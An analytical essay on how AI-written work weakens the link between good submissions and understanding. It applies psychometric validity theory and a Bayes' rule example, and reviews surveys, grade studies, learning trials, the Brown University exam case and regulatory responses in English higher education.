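# Whether evaluations still show understanding when AI can produce the work

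## What an evaluation claims about a person, and how AI help breaks the claim

Exams, job tests, safety analyses and research papers serve different purposes, but people also read them as evidence that someone understands the subject. A university marks an essay and certifies that the student knows the material. A regulator reads a plant's safety documents and concludes that the company running it knows what could go wrong there. AI models can now write many of these things well, so good work may be weak evidence that whoever submitted it understands the subject. The theory for thinking about this problem is much older than these models and comes from psychometrics, the study of what can justifiably be concluded about people from their test results.

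Suppose an engineer submits a correct and complete hazard analysis for a chemical reactor that gives off heat as it runs. The analysis identifies loss of cooling as the main danger, works out how fast the temperature would climb, and lists the safeguards: an alarm, a relief valve, and a supply of cold solvent to stop the reaction. The engineer could have produced the same document by working with the plant's drawings for three weeks, or by giving them to an AI model one afternoon and sending on the reply.

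A relief valve of the right size protects the reactor whether an engineer or an AI calculated the size. The problem arises when a reader infers from the document that the engineer who submitted it could take charge of the reactor, or would notice if next year's change to the recipe made the analysis wrong.

### Constructs, understanding and validity

The attribute that an evaluator wants to measure is called a construct. In the example, it is the engineer's understanding of the reactor's hazards. The psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". A typing test needs little theory, because the employer wants the same skill that the test observes. Understanding has to be postulated because nobody can observe it directly, and no single outside measure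 settles who has it. Cronbach and Meehl held that a test of such an attribute needs construct validation, an argument from many kinds of evidence that the scores reflect the attribute and not something else.

Cronbach and Meehl explained the procedure with an invented test, X. Scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. Using X to predict sweating needs no further justification. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. X might measure academic ambition, if ambitious students sweat when they fail. In that case, threatening the students' money instead of their grades should give a different result. Cronbach and Meehl then added imaginary findings that X correlates 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings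 of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. With these findings, anxiety looks like a much better explanation than ambition.

On this account, validation largely means ruling out rival explanations for good work, and AI help is a new one. An engineer who understands the reactor would probably produce a good hazard analysis, but so would a model. A reader who has only the document has little basis for deciding which explanation is right.

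Cronbach and Meehl also described what it means to attribute a construct to someone: people who have it will, in a certain situation, act in a certain way, with some stated probability. Understanding fits this pattern, because a person who understands a piece of work can explain it, apply it to new cases, predict what a change would do and find errors in it. The engineer who understands the reactor can tell a colleague why loss of cooling is worse than loss of stirring, redo the analysis for a different vessel, say what doubling the batch would do to the temperature, and spot a relief valve sized in the wrong units. This working definition leaves aside what understanding is in itself, but it lists four things an evaluator can ask a person to do. Producing a good document was only ever a sign that the person could do them.

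A person with an AI model could also get help with all four. So a claim about understanding has to state the conditions under which the person was evaluated. Unaided performance is what a person can do with no AI help during the task. AI-assisted performance is what a person and an AI tool produce together.

Validity is how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score or document. Messick (1995) insisted in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that it is not a property of the test itself. Cook and Hatala (2016) illustrate this in *Validation of educational assessments* with the PSA blood test. PSA levels are strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend the test for screening because levels are often high in men without cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. The test is still useful for following a cancer that has already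 been diagnosed and treated, so its validity depends on what it is used for. Similarly, the hazard analysis may be excellent evidence about the reactor but poor evidence about the engineer.

Messick's term "scores" covers work samples, portfolios and measures of institutions as well as exam results. The reasoning therefore also applies to a company that submits a safety analysis.

### Messick's two threats

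Messick named two main ways for an interpretation to go wrong. One is construct under-representation, in which the evaluation fails to cover part of the construct. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper on university mathematics, gives an example. Students routinely learn to state the formal epsilon-delta definition of a limit but cannot build a proof from it or decide whether a given function satisfies it. An exam question that asks for the definition therefore misses most of what a mathematician would mean by understanding a concept, even though it sounds like a test of concepts.

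Construct-irrelevant variance is a difference in scores that comes from something other than the construct. It can lower scores, as when a physics question is so wordy that weak readers fail it. It can also raise them, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. One of Messick's examples is a musician in a sight-reading test who happens to have practised the piece already. The musician plays well, but Messick called the score "invalidly high" because the performance involved no sight-reading.

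Copying an AI model's answer is an extreme form of construct-irrelevant easiness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson et al., 2026) compares it with using the tools that examiners allowed earlier. A book holds facts but doesn't apply them, and a calculator computes but somebody has to decide what to compute, so examiners could redesign their questions to test the work that remained. An AI model given the whole task can often return the whole answer, which may leave no work for the student.

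AI use does not always spoil a score. What counts as irrelevant depends on the construct being measured, and Messick admitted that this is contentious. Skill at communicating mathematics is a contaminant in a test of mathematical knowledge, but it belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that American teachers' standards described. Similarly, an employer who wants to know what people get done with AI has no reason to treat the AI's help as contamination. Even then, Peh and colleagues point out, if a candidate pastes in the task and sends back the reply, the result measures the AI. Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026) state the general rule in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*: anyone who claims that scores from assisted and unassisted work mean the same thing must argue for it rather than assume it.

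Making tasks more realistic does not solve this problem. Woodworth and colleagues describe a student who writes a policy brief, an assignment teachers favour because professionals write them. The teacher wants evidence of judgement, but if an AI model can pick the sources, weigh the positions and draft the recommendations, the student can hand in a convincing brief without making any of those decisions.

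### Kane's chain, from a performance to a decision

The measurement theorist Michael Kane made validation more like a legal argument. An evaluator who acts on a test result has made a series of inferences, and each needs its own support. Cook and Hatala describe four such inferences.

Scoring is the step from a performance to a mark or judgement, as when a reviewer reads the hazard analysis and finds it sound. If AI helped with the analysis, that verdict can still be correct, but the reviewer can no longer assume whose performance it describes. Osano shows the change in a small diagram. The examiner used to infer the student's competence from the observed performance. Now "student competence + AI assistance" leads to the performance, and the examiner sees only their combined result.

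Generalisation is the inference from how someone did on one task to how they would do on similar ones. An engineer who analysed this reactor well could presumably analyse another. If the engineer had AI help, that conclusion may still hold for the engineer and the model together, provided the same model is available next time, but there is no basis for drawing it about the engineer alone.

Extrapolation is the inference from performance on the set task to performance in the real domain, and this is where AI help can do the most damage. For an engineer, the real domain includes a control room at night with the temperature rising, a meeting where a manager proposes to remove an alarm, and the moment when an AI model gives a wrong answer that only the engineer is in a position to notice. Such situations arise more often in some jobs than in others, so the amount of damage varies too.

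The last inference is the decision, such as promoting the engineer or licensing the plant, and it inherits every weakness in the inferences before it. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) quotes Kane's summary that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and that strong evidence for one part does not make up for weakness in another. So adding a second marker, a more detailed marking scheme or a longer assignment improves the scoring of the document but does not help establish who did the thinking.

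Kane's four inferences do not include a separate step for the claim that understanding *caused* the good performance. Some later versions of the chain add one. The preprint *When Students Use AI* uses six inferences and spreads ten AI-related threats across them. One of the six is "explanation", which in this tradition means the step from a consistent score to the attribute behind it. When the goal is to certify understanding, AI help breaks this step first.

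### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after some evidence has come in. For understanding (U) and good work (G) it reads:

P(U given G) = P(G given U) × P(U) ÷ [P(G given U) × P(U) + P(G given not U) × P(not U)]

In an invented example, 60 of 100 candidates understand the subject, and 90% of them produce good work, which makes 54 good pieces. The other 40 do not understand it, but 10% of them produce good work anyway, by luck, by imitation or with a friend's help, which adds 4. Of the 58 good pieces, 54 came from candidates who understand, so a good piece of work raises the probability that its author understands the subject from 60% to 93%.

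If AI raises the 10% to 85% and nothing else changes, the forty people who do not understand turn in 34 good pieces. There are then 88 good pieces, 54 of them from people who understand. The probability that whoever wrote a good piece understands is therefore 61%, compared with 60% before the evaluator has read anything.

The result depends on how often people who understand produce good work compared with people who don't. Without AI the rates were 90% and 10%, so a good piece multiplied the odds of understanding by nine. With AI they are 90% and 85%, and a good piece multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Even if all sixty people who understand produced good work, the chance that a good piece reflected understanding would rise only to 64%. Poor work also becomes weaker evidence. A poor piece used to leave a 14% chance that its author understood, and with AI it leaves 50%, because most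 people who don't understand now produce good work.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good work among those who understand | 90% | 90% |
| Good work among those who do not | 10% | 85% |
| Chance of understanding, given good work | 93% | 61% |
| Chance of understanding, given poor work | 14% | 50% |

The example assumes that everyone who lacks understanding uses AI. If only half of them do, the probability that someone who produced good work understands it rises to 74%, but the evaluator still cannot tell which good pieces to trust. The 85% rate also depends on the task, and for some tasks it will be far lower. Peh and colleagues call this kind of rate the AI floor, the chance that the best low-effort use of AI passes a task without the skill the evaluator is testing.

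Someone who only wanted good documents would be pleased with the change, since there are now 88 instead of 58. It hurts only those who were using the documents to learn about their authors. As with the PSA test, too many positive results come from people who don't have what the test is meant to detect.

### Cheating as one part of validity

In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue that universities have been wrong to treat AI-written work mostly as a form of cheating. They find that scholars don't agree on what cheating is. Some count reading a condensed study guide in place of the set text, and with definitions that broad, researchers can report that more than 90% of students cheat.

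They also don't find the usual reasons for condemning cheating fully convincing. One is that it is unfair to other students. But where universities grade against a fixed standard, one student's unearned mark doesn't lower anyone else's, although incompetent graduates may devalue the degree. Another is that cheaters harm their own learning, but so do part-time jobs and hobbies, which no university punishes. The reason that withstands these objections is that cheating leads a university to certify abilities the student may not have. This is one of several kinds of validity failure. Another occurs when an exam understates what a capable student can do because a disability prevents them from completing it properly.

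If cheating and exclusion are both problems of validity, an evaluator has to weigh them against each other, because a measure against cheating can lower validity overall. Dawson and colleagues give several examples. Remote proctoring, in which software or a distant invigilator watches candidates through their webcams, may deter some cheats but shut out students for whom the technology works badly. AI-detection software may catch some users but leave assessors falsely confident about everyone else. Strict rules against collusion make authorship clearer but discourage students from learning from each other and asking for feedback. Unenforceable rules are especially hazardous because assessors then interpret the results as if everyone had obeyed. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI as a Design Variable*, likewise warn that blanket bans on AI are hard to enforce and may lead students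 to hide their use of it.

Dawson and colleagues conclude from this that an assessment is not much use when the stakes are high if it depends on students not using AI but cannot stop them. The fault lies in the assessment's design. A student whose AI use has invalidated the evidence still gets no credit for that work, but Dawson and colleagues describe this as "simply assessment, not punishment".

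Dawson and colleagues' argument is conceptual. They say that the benefits of anti-cheating measures remain unquantified, and they do not quantify the harms either. Someone deciding whether to proctor an exam can learn from them what to weigh, but not whether the benefits outweigh the harms. Honesty also seems to matter apart from measurement, not least in an engineer who signs a hazard analysis. Their answer is that a university that wants honest graduates should make ethical conduct an explicit outcome and assess it. This is hard because, by their own account, a student who refrains from cheating only for fear of getting caught has not demonstrated integrity, and from the outside that student looks the same as an honest one.

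Still, the central argument seems right, and AI strengthens it. Catching rule-breakers addresses conduct, and Woodworth and colleagues add that even perfectly accurate detection could not settle what a result means where the rules allow some AI use. They propose a stopping rule, fixed in advance, under which the assessor should not count a submitted analysis, whoever or whatever wrote it, as evidence of analytical competence if the student cannot explain the reasoning behind it.

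### The inference was weak before AI

People have long submitted good work that they did not understand. Students copied homework and downloaded answers from assignment-sharing sites. Others paid ghostwriters, a trade large enough that Australia passed a law in 2020 against selling assessed work to students. Supervision did not always prevent cheating, and Dawson and colleagues cite evidence of more third-party cheating in exams than in assignments. They also note that most students never bought work. A ghostwriter charges money, takes time and might reveal the cheating. These obstacles helped to keep the 10% in the worked example from being much larger, and a cheap AI model removes most of them.

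Osano makes a point that applies even to students who had no help. For decades university mathematics tested procedure, such as evaluating an integral by substitution and by parts, as a proxy for understanding, because procedure was easier to mark. One study that Osano cites found that students could solve most exam tasks by imitating methods they had seen. On this view, AI has exposed how much of what universities certified was only the proxy. That is fair, but Osano also grants that a correct solution with correct working used to show the examiner "something real", and much of that information is now lost where students work unsupervised.

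Evaluators can respond in four broad ways. They can supervise people while they work and control which tools they use, so that the 85% falls back towards 10%. They can trace how the work was produced, using drafts, version histories, keystroke logs or software that looks for machine-written text. They can question the author live and treat the answers, rather than the document, as the evidence. Or they can let people use AI during the evaluation, which replaces the claim about what a person can do alone with one about what that person can do with the tool.

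## How far unsupervised work has come apart from what people know

The worked example with Bayes' rule assumed that AI lets 85% of people who don't understand a subject produce good work. The real rate depends on what people use AI for and how well it does the task. Most of the evidence comes from students, because schools and universities often have both supervised and unsupervised scores for the same person.

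### How many students use AI, and for what

In December 2025 a polling firm questioned 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates for the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work, up from 53% two years earlier.

The 94% counts any help at all. Asking AI to explain a concept was the most common use (61%), followed by summarising an article (49%). A student who gets a concept explained and then writes the essay alone may well understand it better than before. A quarter had put AI text into assessed work after editing it. Only 12% had put it in directly, though that was up from 3% in the 2024 survey. Some of this use was legitimate, since a growing number of universities encourage or require it. Markers can therefore rarely assume that a student worked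 unaided, but the 94% is a poor measure of how many students handed in work they didn't understand.

A much larger American survey produced much lower numbers. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley and colleagues from Cornell and the University of Technology Sydney surveyed more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Kapoor of UC Berkeley reports that about two-thirds had used generative AI and almost 40% used it at least monthly. At least 9% of the users had cheated with it, or about 6% of everyone surveyed.

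Part of the difference may be explained by when the surveys were done. The American answers date from spring 2024, and Chirikov told Kapoor that the survey already feels as if it came from "a past life". HEPI also asked about help of any kind, while the American researchers asked about cheating, which students can report only if they know the rule and admit to breaking it. The rules vary from course to course, and some teachers allow AI even in exams. The American researchers asked indirectly to make it easier to answer honestly, but this can't identify students who never realised that their use was forbidden. Reported cheating rose with use, from 7% of monthly users to 26% of daily users. Chirikov doesn't know whether frequent use leads to cheating or whether students inclined to cheat use AI more.

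Neither survey measured what students understood. Goodman (2026) reports in *Use of AI in university coursework making it almost impossible to assess* that England's university regulator calls generative AI tools a "significant risk", but judging the size of that risk requires comparing people's work with what they know.

### AI-written scripts in real exams

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024) describes an early test of how well a student could do with no knowledge at all. In 2023, Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading invented 33 psychology students and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, write their take-home exams in five modules. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to flag 94% of the AI scripts. On average, the AI scripts scored about half a grade boundary higher than real students'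 work, and they scored lower only in the final-year module.

Three years ago, GPT-4 scored above the average student on one university's exams. Current models are far stronger, so that result is now a minimum for what AI can score on them. The study could not show how many real students were submitting AI-written scripts.

### Unsupervised and supervised scores before ChatGPT

Researchers can check whether unsupervised work still reflects knowledge by correlating people's scores on it with their scores on supervised work. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means one set doesn't help predict the other.

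The best-known result in favour of unsupervised exams comes from the pandemic. *Unproctored online exams provide meaningful assessment of student learning* (Chan and Ahn, 2023) examined 18 courses with roughly 2,000 students at a large American university, where exams had moved online without supervision. Students' online scores correlated 0.59 with their supervised scores, and Chan and Ahn concluded that cheating was either uncommon or ineffective. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) compares this with a meta-analysis of ability tests by Steger and colleagues (2020), which found a correlation of 0.58 in the few studies that tested the same people with and without supervision.

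The weakness in Chan and Ahn's conclusion is that the level of the scores mostly doesn't affect a correlation. If everyone in a class gains ten points by looking things up, the strong students stay ahead of the weak ones and the correlation doesn't change. Newton (2023) pointed out that unsupervised scores in Chan and Ahn's own supplementary results were 0.4 standard deviations higher than supervised ones, and 0.7 higher on multiple-choice questions. In surveys that Newton and Essex (2024) reviewed, 30% of students admitted to cheating in online exams before the pandemic and 55% during it.

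So students could have cheated a lot without eliminating the correlation. Still, a correlation of 0.59 means that before students had cheap AI, those who did well unsupervised usually did fairly well when supervised too.

### Homework and grades after ChatGPT

Students' behaviour in unsupervised assessments changed soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, to compare word problems, which a chatbot could solve, with graph problems, which were harder for it. In unsupervised assessments, time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 6.5% to 16.3%), but in supervised assessments it didn't change. Better teaching should have made supervised students faster too, so AI use is the obvious explanation. But response times show only how students did the work,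 and some who used AI may have understood it anyway.

Grades also rose in courses where AI could help most. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. Chirikov used syllabuses published three months before ChatGPT's release to measure the share of each course's tasks that involved writing or coding. Grades in courses with many such tasks followed the same trend as grades in other courses until 2022, then rose relative to them.

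The widely reported rise of 13 percentage points in the share of A grades is the estimated difference between a course consisting entirely of writing and coding tasks and a course with none. The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent* instead describes it as the increase in courses heavy on writing and programming. Writing and coding tasks made up 24% of the average course, which implies an effect of about 3 points. The actual average share of A grades rose from 44% to 48%.

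The better evidence of substitution is that the increase was concentrated in courses with more take-home work. Where take-home work counted for relatively little, having more writing and coding made almost no difference to the share of A grades. Where it counted for more than the median 30% of the grade, the effect was 16 points larger. If AI had mainly been helping students learn, their in-class exams should have improved as well. Chirikov also found no effect for oral presentations, where AI was less help. These results come from one university, and we can't tell from grades which students used AI. Hausman and colleagues (2025) found a similar rise in home-assessed courses at an Israeli university, though Chirikov notes that students returned to campus after the pandemic at about the same time, which may have affected those results.

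Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared homework with supervised exams in three maths courses at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Homework averages were above 90% in every class, while averages on the final ranged from 49% to 79%. Homework scores correlated with final exam scores at 0.41 and 0.55 in the two business calculus classes, at 0.27 and 0.39 in the more advanced Calculus III, and at between −0.18 and 0.52 in seven linear algebra classes. Requiring handwritten homework didn't seem to help, perhaps because students can copy out an AI's solution.

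The data can't establish that AI broke the link between homework and knowledge, as Wang and colleagues interpret it, because they had no classes from before ChatGPT and didn't measure AI use. When almost everyone gets nearly full marks on homework, trivial slips decide the ranking, so the correlation could be low even if students did all the work themselves. The −0.18 they call a "smoking gun" comes from linear algebra, where classes had only 25 to 30 students, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2. The linear algebra final also changed during the year from mostly computation to mostly concepts, and scores dropped sharply with the change.

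The Calculus III results are more persuasive. The midterm and final, both supervised, correlated with each other at 0.69 and 0.54. The exams evidently measured something stable about the students that homework reflected much less.

*Argus* (2026) scored students' homework for signs of AI use and compared those scores with the same students' exam results over several years. The 2,780 students with the fewest signs averaged 73.6% on exams. The average fell steadily as the signs increased, to 42.5% for students with the most. In spring 2020, before these tools were available, students who scored higher on the same measure did slightly better on exams, so the measure doesn't seem simply to pick out a style of work typical of weak students. But students who are already struggling have more reason to turn to AI, so the results don't show how much of the gap AI caused.

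### The Brown University exam

In March 2026 Roberto Serrano, an economics professor at Brown University, gave 86 students a closed-book take-home midterm. Gioino (2026) reports in *Humanity has chosen to become idiots* that Serrano normally gave exams in class but wanted to spare students the stress after a fatal shooting on campus. The class averaged 96 out of 100, and about 40 students had perfect scores. Earlier midterms, which Serrano considered easier, had averaged between 65 and 80. Many exams contained the same convoluted proof of one result, which ChatGPT also produced when given the question.

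Serrano announced that the final would be supervised. Twenty-seven students then dropped the course or missed the final, and about 22 of them had perfect midterm scores. The 59 who took the final averaged 48.8. Serrano concluded that at least 50 of the 86 students had used AI on the midterm.

Scores could also have fallen for innocent reasons. The final might have been harder. Students had three hours instead of eleven, and many were probably more anxious. Some very high midterm scores would also have involved luck that didn't repeat. The averages alone can't rule these out, but Topaz and Bahl noticed that most of them predict a similar drop for everyone, leaving the stronger students ahead. When they simulated classes with generous allowances for such effects, scores on the two exams typically had a correlation between 0.4 and 0.7. In the published scores the correlation was 0.06, and one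 student gained four points while another lost 100.

To check whether the remaining link between midterm and final scores could be due to chance, Topaz and Bahl shuffled the final scores among the students 100,000 times. The real correlation was typical of the shuffled ones (p = 0.65). Their test had a more than 90% chance of detecting a link as strong as the innocent explanations predicted. It would usually have missed a weak link, so midterm scores may still have slightly predicted final scores.

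| Scores compared | Period | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised and supervised exams, 18 US courses (Chan and Ahn) | Before ChatGPT | 0.59 |
| Unsupervised and supervised ability tests (Steger and colleagues) | Before ChatGPT | 0.58 |
| Homework and final, business calculus (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.41 and 0.55 |
| Homework and final, Calculus III (Wang and colleagues) | 2025 | 0.27 and 0.39 |
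| Take-home midterm and supervised final, Brown (Topaz and Bahl) | 2026 | 0.06 |

The figures in the table come from different populations and kinds of work, so together they don't measure a decline. The Brown figure is still unusual. Topaz and Bahl simulated classes under innocent explanations, allowing for any overall drop in scores, and the simulations reproduced the real pattern only if exam scores were mostly noise.

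AI-written midterms would explain the missing link between midterm and final scores, but so would a final that tested different knowledge. In simulations where nobody cheated and the two exams measured unrelated abilities, 41% of classes had a pattern at least as extreme as Brown's. However, Topaz and Bahl know of no public account that says the final covered different material, and the same professor wrote both exams. The shared proof is separate evidence of ChatGPT use. Widespread AI use therefore looks like the best explanation. Serrano's figure of 50 students is less certain, because Topaz and Bahl show that the scores cannot be used to count cheaters reliably or identify them.

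Whatever the cause, students' midterm scores barely predicted their scores on the final.

### Lost evidence and lost learning

A student can score well at home and badly under supervision for two reasons. AI may have hidden how little the student knew all along, or the student may know less because AI did the practice that would have taught the material. A gap between one student's homework and exam scores can't show which happened.

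In the Bayes example, suppose AI use also reduces the number of people who understand the subject from 60 in 100 to 45. The number of good pieces of work falls only from 88 to about 87, so the evaluator would hardly notice a change, but the chance that a good piece came from someone who understands falls from 61% to 46%.

Measuring lost learning requires comparing people who learned with AI and people who learned without it on the same unaided test. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, randomly assigning nearly 1,000 maths students in Turkish schools to practise with an ordinary chatbot, with a modified one, or without AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the unaided exam that followed. Judging the two groups by their practice scores would therefore have ranked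 them in the wrong order. Ansari (2026) notes in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* that the exam took place in the same session, so the trial can't show how long the harm lasts.

The modified chatbot gave hints that teachers had helped to design and avoided giving away answers. Its users scored 127% higher than the no-AI group in practice, but about the same in the exam. The guardrails seem to have prevented the loss of learning, but they made the practice scores even more misleading about how much students had learned.

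Two smaller trials also found lower scores after AI use. Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, gave undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied a subject. Those who had used ChatGPT scored 57.5% on average, against 68.5% for those who had studied without it. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library in a trial at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, against 67% for the others, and weren't significantly faster at the task. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to do better than those who let it write the code. But they chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have learned more because they were more curious.

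The largest estimates of harm come from a non-randomised study of 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12, by researchers at Stockholm University and the University of Hong Kong. According to Fortune (2026), homework scores rose by 18% after pupils took up AI, while monthly exam scores fell by 20% within six months. University entrance exam scores fell by 18% to 24%, with the worst results after two years. Average time spent on homework dropped from 64 minutes to 45, according to The Decoder. This is what one would expect if pupils were skipping practice they needed. But pupils who start using AI may differ from those who don't, or may start when they are already losing interest, so AI may not have caused the whole drop in exam scores.

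AI use doesn't always lower exam scores. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas taught the same course to two groups, encouraging 29 students to use AI with guidance and barring 28 from using it. The groups' exam scores were the same, according to UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn’t. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*. But with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of half a standard deviation. The result also fits the Turkish finding that guidance matters. To Vima reports that an OECD review in January 2026 similarly concluded that handing tasks to AI without any teaching structure improves performance without real gains in learning.

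There is fairly strong evidence that careless AI use can reduce learning, but the size of the effect outside experiments is uncertain. These studies also tested people who were learning something new, so they don't show that an experienced engineer forgets how a reactor works after letting AI draft a hazard analysis.

### Cover letters

Hiring is a clearer example of lost evidence, because applicants don't write cover letters to learn the job. Employers read the letter partly as a sign of ability and effort. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) examined what happened to that sign on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for jobs with a price and a written proposal. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the advertised job.

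Until AI writing tools arrived, employers were willing to pay considerably more for freelancers whose proposals were well tailored. Tailoring a proposal took time, and good freelancers tended to spend longer on it. Once AI could do the tailoring for anyone, a well-tailored proposal no longer distinguished them from other freelancers.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if application letters carried no information at all about ability. In the simulation, employers hired freelancers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often than before AI, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. The best freelancers lost work even though their own letters were as good as ever. These are simulated results, not counts of actual hires.

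## The view that only supervised work without AI shows understanding

In one class at Brown, the average fell from 96 on a take-home midterm to about 49 on a supervised final. Some evaluators conclude from results like this that they can find out what someone understands only by controlling which tools that person can use and taking AI away. Supervised written exams and face-to-face oral exams both allow this.

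The argument depends only on markers being unable to tell which students cheated, not on most students cheating. Supervision stops students from using a model, so the marker doesn't have to work out whether they did. It also keeps working as models improve, because candidates still can't use them. By contrast, a lecturer who finds a take-home question that today's models answer badly has to test it again after every new release.

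In a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, Phil Newton, a neuroscientist at Swansea University, argues that unsupervised exams are unfair to students who follow the rules. These students are punished with lower grades, which they then take into a competitive job market, according to his argument as reported in Times Higher Education's *Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (2026). Employers compare graduates with each other, so an honest student can lose a job to someone who got their marks by using AI. This can happen even when a university grades against a fixed standard, a case in which Dawson and colleagues had doubted that cheating is unfair to other students.

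### Changing the rules and changing the task

In *Talk is cheap*, Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025) distinguish discursive changes to an assessment, which alter only the instructions, from structural changes, which alter the task itself. Discursive changes work only if students know the rule, understand it and choose to follow it, while the success of structural changes doesn't depend on compliance.

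In an article that Stuff reprinted, the three researchers give examples of discursive and structural changes. Telling students that they may use AI only to edit a take-home essay is discursive, while setting a series of in-class writing tasks, so that the teacher can watch the work develop, is structural. In a programming course, telling students not to use AI is discursive, while a live, assessed conversation about the choices they made in their code is structural. To apply the distinction, one can imagine a student who ignores every instruction. If the marker would still learn what that student can do, the change is structural.

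The line between supervised and unsupervised work is less sharp than it looks, because exams also rely on instructions, such as "no phones", that work only when someone enforces them. Enforcement is getting harder as wearable devices increasingly have AI built in. A candidate who can use a model through a pair of glasses is in effect sitting an unsupervised exam. In November 2026 Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, asked exam boards how they were dealing with wearable devices. Its *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) tells boards to have invigilators trained by summer 2027, and warns that "we cannot rely on invigilators alone".

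Corbin and colleagues support the claim that a university shouldn't rely on a rule it can't enforce. This is a weaker claim than many advocates of exams make, and Corbin and colleagues don't conclude that every assessment should be supervised. In a passage that the economics blog *Sex, Drugs and Economics* (2025) quotes, they say that work done over a longer period may suit a teacher who wants students to think deeply and build complex arguments. They would add live discussions and other checkpoints along the way.

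### Why traffic lights fail as measurement

Many universities have relied on rules about how students may use AI. The University of Leeds labels assessments red (no AI), amber (limited use) or green (use encouraged). Other universities, such as Melbourne, ask students to declare how they used AI. Corbin and colleagues call the result an "enforcement illusion". Real traffic lights are backed by police, cameras and the risk of a crash, but nothing stops a student from using AI on a take-home essay labelled red, or reliably reveals whether they did.

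Students do break these rules. Newton (2025) estimated that 22% of the UK students in one survey had cheated in 2023/24. The survey used a modified list experiment. In the standard version, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones, and only some people's lists include the sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' averages shows roughly what share of people the sensitive statement applies to. Almost all the students were confident they understood their university's policy, so clearer rules probably wouldn't have stopped most of the cheating.

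In the worked example with Bayes' rule, a good piece of work meant a 93% chance of understanding when nobody used AI, and 61% when everyone who lacked understanding used it. If 22% of the people who lack understanding ignore the red label on an essay, the chance is about 84%. That might be good enough for some purposes, but the marker doesn't know whether the share in this class is 5%, 22% or 90%, and the label doesn't narrow that range.

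An amber rule, which allows some uses of AI but not others, causes problems even among honest students. Suppose the rule allows AI for generating ideas but not for writing. A student asks a model why a bridge collapsed, and it lists four causes in a sensible order, with a sentence explaining each. The student may use the causes and presumably may not copy the sentences, but it is unclear whether the student may keep the order. In *Blinded by the (traffic) lights* (2026), reposted on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse, Mark Bassett complains that a single piece of work can satisfy one level of such a scale while violating the next. Even if every student obeyed the rule, two essays with the same mark could contain very different amounts of the student's own thinking.

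A green label avoids the compliance problem because it forbids nothing. But the mark then describes the student and the model together.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan objects, in *We need structural changes to assessment rather than discursive changes*, that this dismisses rules too quickly. He argues that clear expectations get teachers and students talking about AI, allow norms to form, and make fairer and more precise misconduct procedures possible. Carrigan is probably right, and Corbin and colleagues accept that the frameworks may help teachers think through the uses of AI. But they object that universities then treat the marks as if the rules had worked, and that staff spend time drafting scales that they could have spent redesigning tasks.

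### What regulators and professional bodies now expect

In November 2026 the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, mostly endorsed supervision. Between June and September, the OfS and Advance HE, a membership body for higher education, had studied universities' responses to AI through round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, reports that more than 300 people from at least 127 institutions took part, including 91 students or student representatives.

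In *Making AI work for students* (2026), the OfS concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without demonstrating the relevant knowledge and skills. Detection tools don't reliably identify AI use, and universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their policy. According to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026), some participants said classmates finished assessed work in minutes and got marks comparable to those of people who had worked unaided.

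Conversations like these can reveal problems, but they can't show how common those problems are, including what share of degrees AI has compromised. The OfS found in them that students are often unclear about what their university allows, whereas respondents to Newton's survey were confident that they knew. Students may be confident and wrong, or the policies may have become more complicated since 2024.

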